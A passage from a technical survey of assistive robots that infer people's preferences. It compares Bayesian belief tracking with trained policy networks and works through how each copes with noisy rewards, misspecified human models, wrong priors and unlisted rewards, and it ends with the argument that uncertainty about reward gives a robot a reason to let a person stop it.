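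Chan and colleagues trained a network for the later bandit paper partly because a Monte Carlo planner needed too much computation per action to be practical. They tested each robot on 100,000 games of 50 rounds, or five million decisions. At one second per decision, a planner would need 58 days per test, while a network that took a millisecond would need less than an hour and a half.

If a planner simulates 2,000 futures for each decision, and each lasts about 25 rounds on average, it simulates 50,000 rounds per decision and 2.5 million per game. After ten games, it has simulated as many rounds as the network did in all of its training. A training round takes more computation than a planning round because the program also computes gradients, but over thousands of games the network still uses far less computation than the planner.

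Planning may take less computation than training a network if the robot will help one person only a few times. It also suits a designer who expects to revise the human model often, since each revision would require retraining the network. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan describes using deep reinforcement learning to solve a complicated POMDP as arguably one of the bandit paper's two main contributions.

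### How many samples an action needs

The number of simulated episodes that training takes depends heavily on noise. Suppose an action earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, and it is right 60% of the time. Its average reward μ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and its variance σ² is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The average of $n$ samples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the true average to be two standard errors above zero, the program needs

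$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2}{\mu^2} = \frac{4 \times 0.96}{0.04} = 96$$

A policy gradient credits the action with the sum of this reward and all that follow, including rewards for the person's own work and for the robot's later actions. If these other rewards add independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, the variance rises to 100.96 and the program needs about 10,000 samples. For an action that is right only 51% of the time, it needs about 10,000 samples without the extra noise and about a million with it. Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar explanation for PPO's failure in Minecraft, where the assistant earns or loses one point per block while the person is also building.

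Labels for θ don't contain this extra noise. In the building game, the training program has the house plan, so it can check whether a block belongs where the assistant might put it. About 96 checks are enough to show that a block is right more often than wrong. The plan also gives the correct block for all 1,100 positions, whereas a reward tests only the block that the assistant placed. Neighbouring positions are often alike, so these labels provide much less information than 1,100 independent samples, but still far more than one.

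Labels can't replace rewards completely. The breakfast robot can learn from labels how likely the person is to prefer tea, but not whether to spend Tuesday watching her. It still needs a planner, or a policy trained on rewards, to turn its predictions into actions.

### Critics that see θ

The training program can also reduce noise in the rewards themselves by giving θ to the *critic*, the network whose estimate of the return serves as the baseline. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, when θ is no longer available.

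For example, suppose half of the simulated people will earn 30 points over the rest of the episode and the other half will earn 10, because they want different things. These totals have a standard deviation of 10, and the robot's next action has almost no effect on them. If the history doesn't yet reveal θ, a critic given only the history predicts 20 for everyone, which removes none of this noise. A critic given θ predicts 30 for one group and 10 for the other, which removes it. With that critic, the action that is right 60% of the time again needs about 96 samples instead of 10,000.

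Giving the critic θ doesn't bias the gradient, since a baseline can depend on anything fixed before the action. But the return also depends on what the robot has learned, which θ and the visible state don't include. On Tuesday, a person who prefers tea can expect more reward from a robot that watched her on Monday than from one that served a guess. A critic without the history gives the same estimate in both cases. Subtracting that estimate from the complete observed return adds no bias. When λ is near 0, however, the advantage estimator uses the critic's estimate in place of later rewards, so watching on Monday gets no credit for the better breakfasts that follow. The robot then learns to pursue immediate reward, much as QMDP does. Giving the critic both the history and θ avoids this.

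*Assistax* tests some methods on its care tasks using critics that see the observations of both the robot and the simulated person. With PPO, both these critics and critics limited to one agent's observations were among the best performers. However, when the tasks include preferences, the robot observes them too, so this comparison doesn't test the benefit of giving the critic access to θ when the policy lacks it.

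### Tuned recurrent networks

The amount of training also depends on how well engineers design the recurrent network. Many studies have used recurrent networks as a baseline and found that they performed poorly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, compared a carefully tuned recurrent network with six specialised methods on 21 problems that researchers had already used to test those methods. The recurrent network did about as well or better on 18 of them.

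Some simple choices of network design and algorithm made a large difference. The network worked better when the policy and the critic had separate memories, and with a shared memory it failed to learn either of two simple tasks. Algorithms that reuse stored data generally did better than those that discard it, such as PPO. On one simulated robot, switching from one data-reusing algorithm to another raised the return from 311 to 2,124.

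Compared with variBAD, which trains a separate network to infer the task, the recurrent network did much better on one of variBAD's three original problems and worse on the other two. Ni and colleagues attribute the worse results partly to their learning algorithm, since algorithms of this kind also did worse on these tasks when nothing was hidden.

These results show that a poor score for one recurrent network may reflect its design. They don't show how recurrent networks compare with planners that have the correct model, because the specialised methods in the comparison were also learned. Ni and colleagues report the best design they found for each set of problems, so a first attempt would probably do worse. In many of the problems, the network received its past rewards as input, which raised the return on one task from 982 to 1,345. An assistive robot that never sees its rewards would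 not have this input.

The study also shows that saving data can conflict with saving computation. On simulated robots with unknown friction and density, the recurrent network needed far fewer simulated steps than a specialised method, but took 17.5 times as long to process the same number of steps. Ni and colleagues think saving samples often matters more than saving computation. This makes sense when samples come from a real robot, but less so when they come from a fast simulator.

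More recent tests differ on how much a trained memory helps. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), an agent works with two partners that repeat fixed cycles of actions from a random starting point. Recurrent policies learned to identify the cycles and predict the partners' next actions, while policies without memory did worse. In *Assistax*, by contrast, recurrent versions of PPO did no better than versions without memory, and one did worse. A robot that observes the person's preferences has less to remember, which may explain part of the difference.

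*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) finds that agents can solve several POMDPs even when the recurrent layers keep their random initial weights and only the other layers learn. This fits Mikulik and colleagues' finding that a decoder could often recover the correct belief from an untrained network. If this holds for harder problems, training could skip much of the work of learning what to remember. But the paper covers only a limited set of benchmarks, and untrained recurrent layers may not keep the right details over a long interaction.

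### Faster simulators

A faster simulator can make it practical to train on many episodes, though it doesn't reduce the number needed. *Assistax* runs 1,024 copies of a care task at once on a graphics processor. In the bed-bathing task it simulates about 40,000 steps per second, compared with 97 for an older simulator, Assistive Gym, running a single copy on an ordinary processor. Its headline 412-fold speed-up comes from this comparison. The gain in complete training runs is smaller. A typical run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes, compared with about 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym, though the two runs also differ in other ways.

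The saving matters most when researchers tune a method. *Assistax* tried 168 combinations of settings for each method and task. If each run took the typical time, running all 168 one after another for one method on one task would take 56 hours, compared with 58 days at the older speed.

*Assistax* is fast because it simulates rigid bodies with basic shapes and ignores collisions that are unlikely to matter. Cloth, soft bodies and detailed surfaces would slow it down considerably, so a designer training a robot to dress someone may have to choose between many crude episodes and fewer realistic ones.

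This speed also helps training more than planning. At 40,000 steps per second, advancing all 1,024 copies by one step takes about 26 milliseconds. Javdani and colleagues' joystick controller has 20 milliseconds for each decision, so a planner using the simulator this way couldn't simulate even one step before the deadline. A smaller batch might finish sooner, but it would give the planner fewer possible futures to compare.

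### Why the bandit and Minecraft favour different methods

PPO outperformed a planner in Chan's bandit but failed in Minecraft, where AssistanceZero succeeded by combining a learned goal predictor with tree search. The noise formula helps explain PPO's results. Total rewards in the bandit have a standard deviation of about 3.3. Among learners with clear room to improve, the recurrent robot's smallest gain was 0.14, for Thompson sampling. Detecting an average gain of 0.14 takes about 2,200 games (4 × 3.3² / 0.14²). Chan used a batch size of 250,000. If this counts rounds, as it does in the later paper, each batch contained nearly 17,000 games. The robot also has only five actions, so it tries each of them often.

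In Minecraft, the assistant has more than 20,000 actions, and most blocks it could place would be wrong. A reward gives information about one action, mixed with noise from everything else that happens. Labels for the house plan help much more here than in the bandit, because they give information about the whole house at once.

POMCP would struggle in Minecraft too. With about 10^400 possible plans, a few thousand particles would almost certainly not include the person's plan, and the first few blocks she placed might rule out every particle. AssistanceZero avoids this by learning to predict the goal and future reward, which POMCP doesn't do. Its success therefore doesn't show that an ordinary planner would beat PPO in this game. Chan's results also leave open whether planning with a learned predictor would fail in the bandit.

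AssistanceZero's training took a lot of computation because it simulated 100 futures before each action, or about 820 million over 8.2 million game steps. Nearly all of this computation is needed before the assistant starts helping people, since the trained network did just as well without search in tests by Laidlaw and colleagues.

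## When the model of the human is wrong

A belief tracker uses the human model as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and a policy learner uses it to simulate people, so an error in the model affects both. Suppose two teams design the breakfast robot, one with a belief tracker and the other with a trained network. Both teams assume that the person follows her preference on 80% of mornings, but she follows it on only 60%. Both robots watch on Monday and Tuesday, and if she makes tea on both days, they serve tea from Wednesday on. By then the belief tracker gives a probability of 0.94 that she prefers tea, when the correct figure is 0.69.

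This error hardly affects the reward. Either robot earns an average of 2.896 over the week, while the best plan for a 60% person, which serves Monday's drink from Tuesday on, earns 2.900. The error would matter more if the robot could ask her which drink she prefers. On Wednesday, after two matching cups, it would value a truthful answer at 0.18, but the answer would be worth 0.92.

The robots do well here because her choice of tea is still evidence that she prefers it, though weaker evidence than they assume. A robot can do far worse if it is wrong about the reasons for her choices.

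### Mistaking a learner for an expert

Chan and colleagues analyse a robot that pulls whichever arm the person has suggested most often. They prove that if the person is an expert, who knows the payouts and makes only occasional, independent mistakes, the robot's expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. With two arms whose average payouts differ by 0.3, and an expert who picks the better one 80% of the time, the limit is 1.5 points.

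Their Proposition 4 says that the same robot can go on losing reward for ever if the person is a *greedy learner*, who suggests the arm with the best average so far. The proof uses two arms, one with an average payout she already knows and one she has to learn about. For example, suppose the familiar arm pays 0.5 and the new arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. She suggests the new arm first, and the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion. The game can then go as follows:

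1. The robot pulls the new arm, which pays nothing. This happens 20% of the time.
2. Her average for the new arm is now 0, so she suggests the familiar one. Each arm has one suggestion, and the robot pulls the familiar arm.
3. That pull teaches her nothing about the new arm, so she suggests the familiar arm again. It is now her most frequent suggestion, and the robot pulls it again.

Step 3 then repeats forever, with a loss of 0.3 points per round. Averaged over all games, the loss is at least 0.06 points per round, or 60 points over 1,000 rounds.

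A greedy learner can get stuck like this even without a robot. The robot could get her out by pulling the new arm again, but under its model it has no reason to. The robot counts each repeated suggestion as fresh evidence, although she repeats herself only because she has learned nothing new. Chan and colleagues prove that if the robot also tries every arm from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping, the share of rounds it spends on the wrong arm falls to zero.

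### When watching makes the estimate worse

Chan and colleagues also measured how the same mistake affects an explicit posterior. A program observed a simulated person choose among four arms five times and computed a posterior over the payout probabilities, using either the correct model of her or one that assumed she was an expert. The table shows the logarithm of the probability density that each posterior gave to the true payouts. The prior's score is 0, so a negative score means the program would have done better to ignore her choices.

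| How she chooses | Correct model | Treated as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Greedy with noise | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |

The program learned almost nothing from five choices by the last two learners when it had the correct model, because so much of their early behaviour is exploration. With the wrong model, it mistook this exploration for preference, and its posterior ended up worse than the prior. It still learned something with the wrong model from the two learners whose choices reveal the most about their payouts.

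### Robots trained on the wrong person

Chan and colleagues trained six robots, each with one kind of simulated person, then tested every robot with every kind to see how well the policies work when the person differs from the one in training. The table shows the change in the person's total reward over 50 rounds, compared with playing alone. Each column is one robot.

| Actual person | Trained on greedy with noise | Trained on win-stay-lose-shift | Trained on Thompson sampling | Trained on upper credible limit | Trained on Gittins index | Trained on expert |
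|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with noise | **2.13** | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | **3.75** | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | **0.60** | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | **2.43** | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | **−0.71** | −1.50 |
| Expert | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | **1.46** |

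The greedy-with-noise learner gains 2.13 points with the robot trained on people like her but loses 3.95 with the robot trained on experts, which leaves four of the five learners worse off than if they had played alone. Chan and colleagues found similar results in the versions of the game where the robot moves first or takes turns with the learner.

Some wrong models are much less harmful than others. The robot trained on the greedy-with-noise learner helps every learner except the Gittins learner, which no robot helps. Averaged over the five learners, it adds 0.81 points, while the robot trained on experts subtracts 1.27. A designer who didn't know how people learn would do better here to assume a crude learner than an expert.

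The results in the table reflect both errors in the human model and errors in training. With the Thompson sampling learner, the robot trained on win-stay-lose-shift did slightly better than the one trained on Thompson sampling. This could not happen if the latter had learned to respond optimally, because it would then do at least as well with that learner as any other robot.

### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

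Chan and colleagues wrote their simulated people by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a builder in their Minecraft game, and six of the models learned from recordings of real players. They recorded five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before, in 18 games. The person built alone in half of the games and with an experienced player's help in the rest.

Two models learned only from reward. One used PPO with an entropy bonus, which approximates the common assumption that people choose well but with some noise, and the other used AlphaZero. Three models imitated the recorded players, using the solo games, the assisted games or both. The last three used *piKL*, which starts from an imitator and runs a tree search for actions that earn more reward while staying close to what the imitator would do.

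The table compares four of the models with real people. *Cross entropy* is the average log loss on the actions of real players, so lower is better.

| Model | Cross entropy, playing alone | Cross entropy, with an assistant | House built after 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
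| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

A uniform guess over 20,000 actions would have a cross entropy of about 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than that at predicting people. A belief tracker that used the PPO model as a likelihood would assign almost no probability to ordinary behaviour. A noisier model might have predicted people better, but it would have built more slowly.

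The imitator predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate over a game, and after ten minutes it has built about half as much as a real person. piKL predicts slightly less accurately but builds at close to human speed. A Bayes update needs accurate probabilities for the next action, while training and planning also need a simulated person who behaves realistically over a whole game. One setting in piKL controls how strongly it is pulled towards the imitator. Raising it improved prediction, with cross entropy falling from 1.98 to 1.91, but reduced the share built after ten minutes from 75% to 65%.

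The recordings are also evidence against the standard human model's assumption that a person's action depends only on the current state and θ. Removing the imitator's memory raised its cross entropy from 1.89 to 2.13. With memory, the imitator can use a person's earlier actions, which may reveal how skilled she is.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight, for 100 games per pair. Most assistants saved the simulated person work without reducing how much of the house got built. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. In the study with sixteen participants, the researchers used only the assistant trained with piKL on all the games. The ranking of human models therefore comes from tests with simulated partners, most of which learned from the same five people.

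### Allowing for several kinds of person

A designer who isn't sure how people choose can include that uncertainty in the hidden state. Suppose the breakfast robot gives equal probability to two kinds of person, one who follows her preference on 80% of mornings and one who picks a drink at random. It uses the drinks she makes to compute a joint posterior over her kind and her preference. After two cups of tea, it gives a probability of 0.75 that she prefers tea, compared with 0.94 if it assumed she was the first kind, and the probability that she picks at random falls from 0.5 to 0.42. If she makes one of each instead, the probability that she prefers tea stays at 0.5 and the probability that she picks at random rises to 0.61.

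Policy learning can do the same by drawing each simulated person's kind at random along with her θ. With either method, the designer has to think of the right kind of person beforehand. Neither of the two kinds above is still learning what she likes, so neither robot would have a reason to let someone who is still learning taste both drinks.

Some planners already infer a person's biases along with her reward. Dieckow and Murena's adviser, for example, learns how often she takes advice. But knowing the bias doesn't guarantee much improvement. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) simulates a person whose choices follow *cumulative prospect theory*, in which losses weigh more than gains and small probabilities seem larger than they are. The robot is given the exact form of her bias and observes which class of outcome each pull of an arm produces,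 but not what that outcome is worth to her. It therefore searches for values that would explain her choices, then removes the distortion.

| Which arm is better | Unbiased learner | Biased learner alone | Biased learner with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risky one | 100.4 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| The safe one | 155.9 | 161.4 | 159.2 |

When the risky arm was better, the robot closed only about 12% of the gap, and the gain wasn't statistically significant. When the safe arm was better, the human's caution had been helping her, and the correction removed some of that benefit. The paper attributes part of the remaining error to her exploration, which the robot's help also changes.

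*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) learns both how each user responds to a system's settings and which outcomes that user prefers. After 1,000 queries, the method's errors were similar across four families of simulated users. This suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on one assumption about how people respond, although none of the users were real people.

### Learning from the actions of a new person

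A varied population can still leave people out. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) train a robot that keeps learning about a new person after training ends. In one task, a robot arm has to scratch an itch on the arm of someone with limited movement. She knows where the itch is, but the robot has to infer its location from how she moves.

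Their method, PALM, trains a recurrent encoder to turn the last four steps of interaction into four numbers, $z_t$. A decoder $D$ then predicts the person's next action from these numbers. Training minimises

$$\| D(z_t) - a^H_{t+1} \|^2 + c\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where the second term keeps the distribution of $z_t$ close to a standard normal distribution, so that similar people get similar numbers. The policy chooses its actions from $z_t$ and the current observation. It learns with PPO and also by imitating expert robots that know where the itch is.

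The first term needs only the person's actions, which the robot can still see after training. With a new person, the robot collects 25 episodes, about two and a half minutes of interaction, and takes up to five gradient steps on the same loss. It therefore updates its policy's weights for each new person without seeing a reward, whereas an ordinary trained policy's weights stay fixed.

He et al. held out a quarter of the possible targets or itch positions from training. The table shows rewards scaled so that an assistant that knows the hidden information scores 1.

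| Task | Recurrent policy: familiar people | Recurrent policy: new people | PALM: familiar people | PALM: new people | PALM: new people, after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a hidden target | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Itch along a line | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| The same, with three activity levels | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

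PALM did better with new people in all four tests, but it still lost much of its reward in some of them. The gains from adapting are small, and in the first two tests they are well within the variation between training runs. Variety in the population may also lower PALM's score, which fell from 0.58 to 0.34 even with familiar people when the population included people with three levels of activity.

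Encoders trained to reproduce each simulated person's known parameters did worse than PALM with new people. Using these parameters as labels works well when the robot will meet people from the same population, but the parameters are unavailable for real people, whose actions can still be observed.

This experiment only partly tests a wrong model of the human. The new people differ mainly in where they itch, so it also tests a prior that left out part of the arm. They still come from the same procedure, which trains a simulated person and a robot together. He and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it requires generating such a population, and they expect PALM to fail with someone who acts adversarially.

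### A guarantee for adaptive policies

In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) prove a limit on how much reward an assistant can lose when it infers a person's type from her actions and acts on an imperfect estimate. The type, θ, describes both her preferences and the behaviour that follows from them. The assistant sees rewards during training but not afterwards.

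They propose two such assistants, both of which explicitly infer the person's type and use policies prepared beforehand. AdaptPool computes the best policy for each of a set of types, then uses the one whose type is closest to its current estimate. AdaptDQN trains a single network that takes the estimate as an input.

Suppose the estimate $\hat\theta$ is within a distance ε of the truth. If $J$ is the expected return when helping the real person, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for type θ, then

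$$J(\pi^*_{\hat\theta}) \ \ge\ J(\pi^*_{\theta}) - \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{I\,\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}\; r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here α limits how fast the reward changes with θ, and β limits how fast her behaviour changes with θ. $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. The *influence* $I$, between 0 and 1, measures how much her actions can change the next state. For AdaptPool, ε is the inference error plus the largest distance from any type to the nearest type in the pool.

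If she has no influence, a small error in θ loses the assistant little reward. With γ at 0.99, as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, and with α, β and $r_{\max}$ all equal to 1, an error of 0.01 loses it at most 1 point out of a possible 100. If her influence is 0.1, the last term alone is 141, which is more than the assistant could lose. The guarantee confirms that better estimates lead to better help, but it gives little indication of how good an estimate has to be in a long task.

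Both adaptive assistants were tested with 441 types of simulated user who collect two kinds of fruit on a five-by-five grid. Each kind is worth between −1 and 1 to the user, and the assistant must keep out of her way. The best fixed policies avoided both kinds, so they were safe with every user but did not help collect fruit. The adaptive assistants did much better in the worst case. They sometimes estimated θ badly when different values of θ produced the same behaviour, but they still did much better than the fixed policies for those users.

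The theorem assumes that the assistant knows how each type of person behaves and is unsure only which type it is helping. It doesn't cover someone who follows a rule that isn't among those types, unless one of the types resembles her. It also assumes that her behaviour doesn't change, and the assistant never acts to learn about her.

### Searching for ordinary movements that cause failures

Designers can also look for the people a robot would fail with before it meets any. A simple way is to train a simulated person to make the robot do as badly as possible, but the result may move in ways that no patient would. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, instead train her to maximise

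$$-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H)$$

where $R$ is the reward she and the robot earn, $\pi_H$ is the original simulated person and $\pi'_H$ is the altered one. The distance $D$ comes from a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell their movements apart. With λ at 0, she is a pure saboteur, and with a very large λ, she behaves like the original.

The RIGID method repeats this for many values of λ. It plots how badly the robot does against how often the discriminator mistakes the altered person for the original. The outer edge of these points shows the worst result the search found at each level of naturalness, and a smaller area under it means a more robust robot. This is more informative than a single worst case because a robot that fails only when the person moves bizarrely may be safe enough to use, unlike one that fails with ordinary movements.

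On a simulated itch-scratching task, policies trained for robustness, including some trained with varied populations, did better on this measure than a policy trained with one partner. RIGID still found natural-looking movements that made the robust policies fail. Further training on such failures improved an ordinary policy. In a study with ordinary users and an expert who tried to make the robot fail, RIGID found failures more effectively than manual effort, and its scores helped predict how well policies performed with users.

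In these experiments, a movement counts as "natural" if it resembles the simulated person's movements. If the simulated person moves differently from real patients, the discriminator may reject movements that are common in a hospital and accept some that never occur. He et al. note that recordings of real people could replace the simulated person.

### Giving a planner and a network the same wrong model

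Chan and colleagues treated learners as experts in two tests, one with an explicit posterior and one with a trained policy. They measured probability density in one test and reward in the other, so the results can't be compared to find out whether belief tracking or policy learning copes better with this error.

In an earlier study, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) gave the same imperfect human model to a planner and to PPO. The task was based on the game Overcooked, with two cooks sharing a kitchen, where they fill a pot with onions and serve the soup. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitators on separate halves of the data. One served as the human model, and the other stood in for the real person in the tests.

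A PPO agent trained with the first imitator did much better when paired with the second than agents trained only with copies of themselves or with other agents. A planner that used the first imitator as its model of the human could do much worse than one with the correct model, because the two cooks got stuck. Planning with a human model beat planning for an ideal partner only when the model was exactly right.

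The methods also differed in other ways, so this is only tentative evidence that trained policies tolerate errors better. Planning was computationally feasible in only two kitchens, and only with imitators that always acted the same way in the same situation. PPO also trained with copies of itself before training with the human model. Most importantly for assistance, both cooks knew the goal, so neither method had to infer a reward.

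Carroll and colleagues also tested their trained agents with real people, and found that an imperfect model of the human can still help. The PPO agent trained with the imitator did better than the agents trained without human data in most kitchens, and significantly better in some, even though the imitator predicted these people much less accurately.

More recent tests with people do not settle the comparison. Qiu and colleagues' flight task comes close to doing so, because the explicit Bayesian assistant and the language models trained on its guesses relied on the same simulated users. The language models did better with real people, but their earlier training on human text may have given them information about travellers that the Bayesian assistant lacked. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested a policy, trained in simulation, that alerts a busy supervisor when the robot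 needs her. Predictions of how much her help would achieve averaged 0.63, close to the measured 0.65, but the robot didn't have to infer what she wanted.

None of these studies compares the rewards earned by a belief tracker and a trained policy when both are given the same wrong human model and neither is told θ. Chan and colleagues' bandit would be suitable for this comparison. If both methods found the best policy for the wrong model, and that policy were unique, they would perform the same as long as the person's actions were possible under that model.

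A belief tracker and a trained policy network could differ after behaviour that the model of the human rules out. Suppose the designer assumes that a person always makes the breakfast drink she prefers, either tea or coffee. She makes tea on Monday, and the robot serves tea until it breaks down on Thursday, when she makes coffee. Both preferences now have a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and the belief tracker has no posterior unless the designer has provided for this case. The network still chooses a drink on Friday, but its training included no such person, so it could choose either.

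## When the prior or the set of possible rewards is wrong

A person may choose her actions exactly as the human model predicts and still want something that the designer thought unlikely or never considered. The robot can correct a prior that gives her θ too little probability by watching her, but it can't correct one that gives her θ zero probability this way.

### A prior with the wrong weights

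Suppose half of all people prefer tea, but the breakfast robot starts with a belief of 0.9 in tea. The odds on tea are then 9 to 1, and each cup of coffee divides them by four. After two cups of coffee the belief in coffee is 0.64, and after four it is 0.97. For any two values of θ,

$$\frac{b_t(\theta)}{b_t(\theta')} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta')} \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\pi_H(a^H_i \mid s_i, \theta)}{\pi_H(a^H_i \mid s_i, \theta')}$$

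The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by a likelihood factor for each observed action, so enough informative actions outweigh any prior that gives the true θ some probability.

But the robot has to see those actions. In the five-day breakfast week, a robot that starts at 0.9 serves tea every morning, because it expects 4.5 points from doing so and 4.43 from watching first. It never sees the person choose, so its belief stays at 0.9 and it earns no points all week if the person prefers coffee. Averaged over the real population, the robot earns 2.5 points instead of 4.06. With seven mornings, the robot expects slightly more from watching first (6.33 against 6.30), so it watches and can discover its mistake. A network trained to optimality on simulated people, 90% of whom prefer tea, would behave the same way.

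### A reward that nobody listed

Now suppose the person wants cocoa. The designer knows that people sometimes make cocoa but assumes that nobody likes it best. In the human model, a person makes her favourite drink on 80% of mornings and each of the other two on 10%.

She makes cocoa twenty mornings in a row. Each cup has a probability of 0.1 under either preference, tea or coffee, so the robot's belief stays at 0.5 for each. The probability that she prefers cocoa started at zero and stays there, because Bayes' rule can only multiply it. If that prior had been one in a million, seven cups would have raised the probability to 0.68.

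The robot can also become confident in a wrong answer. If she makes cocoa on 80 of 100 mornings, tea on 15 and coffee on 5, the cocoa cancels out of the comparison between tea and coffee. The ten extra cups of tea make the odds 8^10, or about a billion to one, in favor of tea.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that such errors may not fade with time. In a model where a person gives a robot orders, a robot whose set of possible rewards leaves out something she cares about keeps taking suboptimal actions indefinitely, with positive probability.

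A trained network has the same problem. No simulated person prefers cocoa, so the network is unlikely to learn to serve it. Twenty cups of cocoa in a row would have a probability of 10^−20 in the simulator, so training doesn't determine how the network responds to that sequence.

### Changing the prior afterwards

An engineer who discovers that the prior was wrong can correct a belief tracker without going back over the history:

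$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\theta)\, \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}$$

For the robot that started with a prior of 0.9 on tea and saw two cups of coffee, changing the prior to 0.5 lowers the belief in tea from 0.36 to 0.06. QMDP can use the new belief at once, because its stored values for each θ don't depend on the prior. Point-based value iteration computed plans for beliefs reachable from the old prior, so it may need to run again.

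Adding cocoa takes more work, since a probability of zero stays at zero under the formula. The engineer has to write a likelihood for people who prefer cocoa, replay the history and plan for the new θ.

A trained policy's weights encode the prior from the mix of simulated people used in training, so changing the prior requires more training. If the network outputs a posterior, an engineer can reweight it with the same formula, but a policy that acts on the reweighted posterior may never have been trained on such beliefs. A learned predictor can sometimes handle goals that were not in its training data, as AssistanceZero did with new houses, although those houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

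### Noticing that no candidate fits

Twenty cups of cocoa are very improbable under both listed preferences, but Bayes' rule loses this information when it rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A robot can keep it by adding the hypothesis that the person picks drinks at random. If this hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, three cups of cocoa raise it to 0.97. A random chooser picks three cocoas with probability 1/27, while someone who prefers tea or coffee does so with probability 1/1,000.

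Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply this idea to a robot arm. Their robot keeps a joint belief over θ and a number β, which measures how well θ explains the person's input. When she demonstrates a movement $x$, its probability is

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, \theta^\top \Phi(x)}$$

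where Φ lists features of the movement, such as the cup's distance from the table, and θ weights them into a cost. If β is zero, every movement is equally likely under every θ, so the demonstration leaves the belief about θ unchanged. If β is low for every θ, the robot has evidence that its list of features is incomplete. Doubling θ has the same effect as doubling β, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1.

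Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's 19 candidates for θ combined three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct θ with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Distance from the person's body was not among the features, and when people tried to keep the cup away from themselves, the robot's belief spread over all 19 candidates at the lowest values of β.

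The method failed when a listed feature happened to explain the movement. With the person in a different position, some paths that avoided her body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that she cared about the laptop. People also gave poor demonstrations of keeping the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the cost function is lowest when the cup moves down to the table immediately and stays there. The robot recovered the right θ only by combining all twelve demonstrations.

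Bobu and colleagues adapted the method for a robot that learns from pushes while it moves. The robot estimates β by comparing each push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A sideways shove that slightly lowers the cup is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. The robot then changes θ in proportion to the probability that the known features explain the push.

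Twelve more people corrected the arm using both this method and one that learned fully from every push. When their corrections concerned a feature the robot lacked, the new method brought the movement significantly closer to what they had been asked to teach (p = 0.001). The methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not find it better at completing the task or understanding them.

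This is expected, because the method keeps a robot from learning the wrong thing but does not supply the missing feature. The method also can't distinguish a missing reward from a wrong human model, just as the breakfast robot can't distinguish someone who likes cocoa from someone who picks at random and happens to make cocoa. With a richer set of rewards, some candidate will fit almost any single demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to detect a problem.

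### When the robot ignores a correction

A person can limit the damage from a wrong reward if the robot lets her stop it. Uncertainty about θ can give the robot a reason to let her. Suppose that, under the robot's belief, an action is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and stopping is worth 0. Taking the action is worth 0.2 on average, while letting a person who knows the action's value decide is worth 0.6, because she would stop the robot when the action is worth −1.

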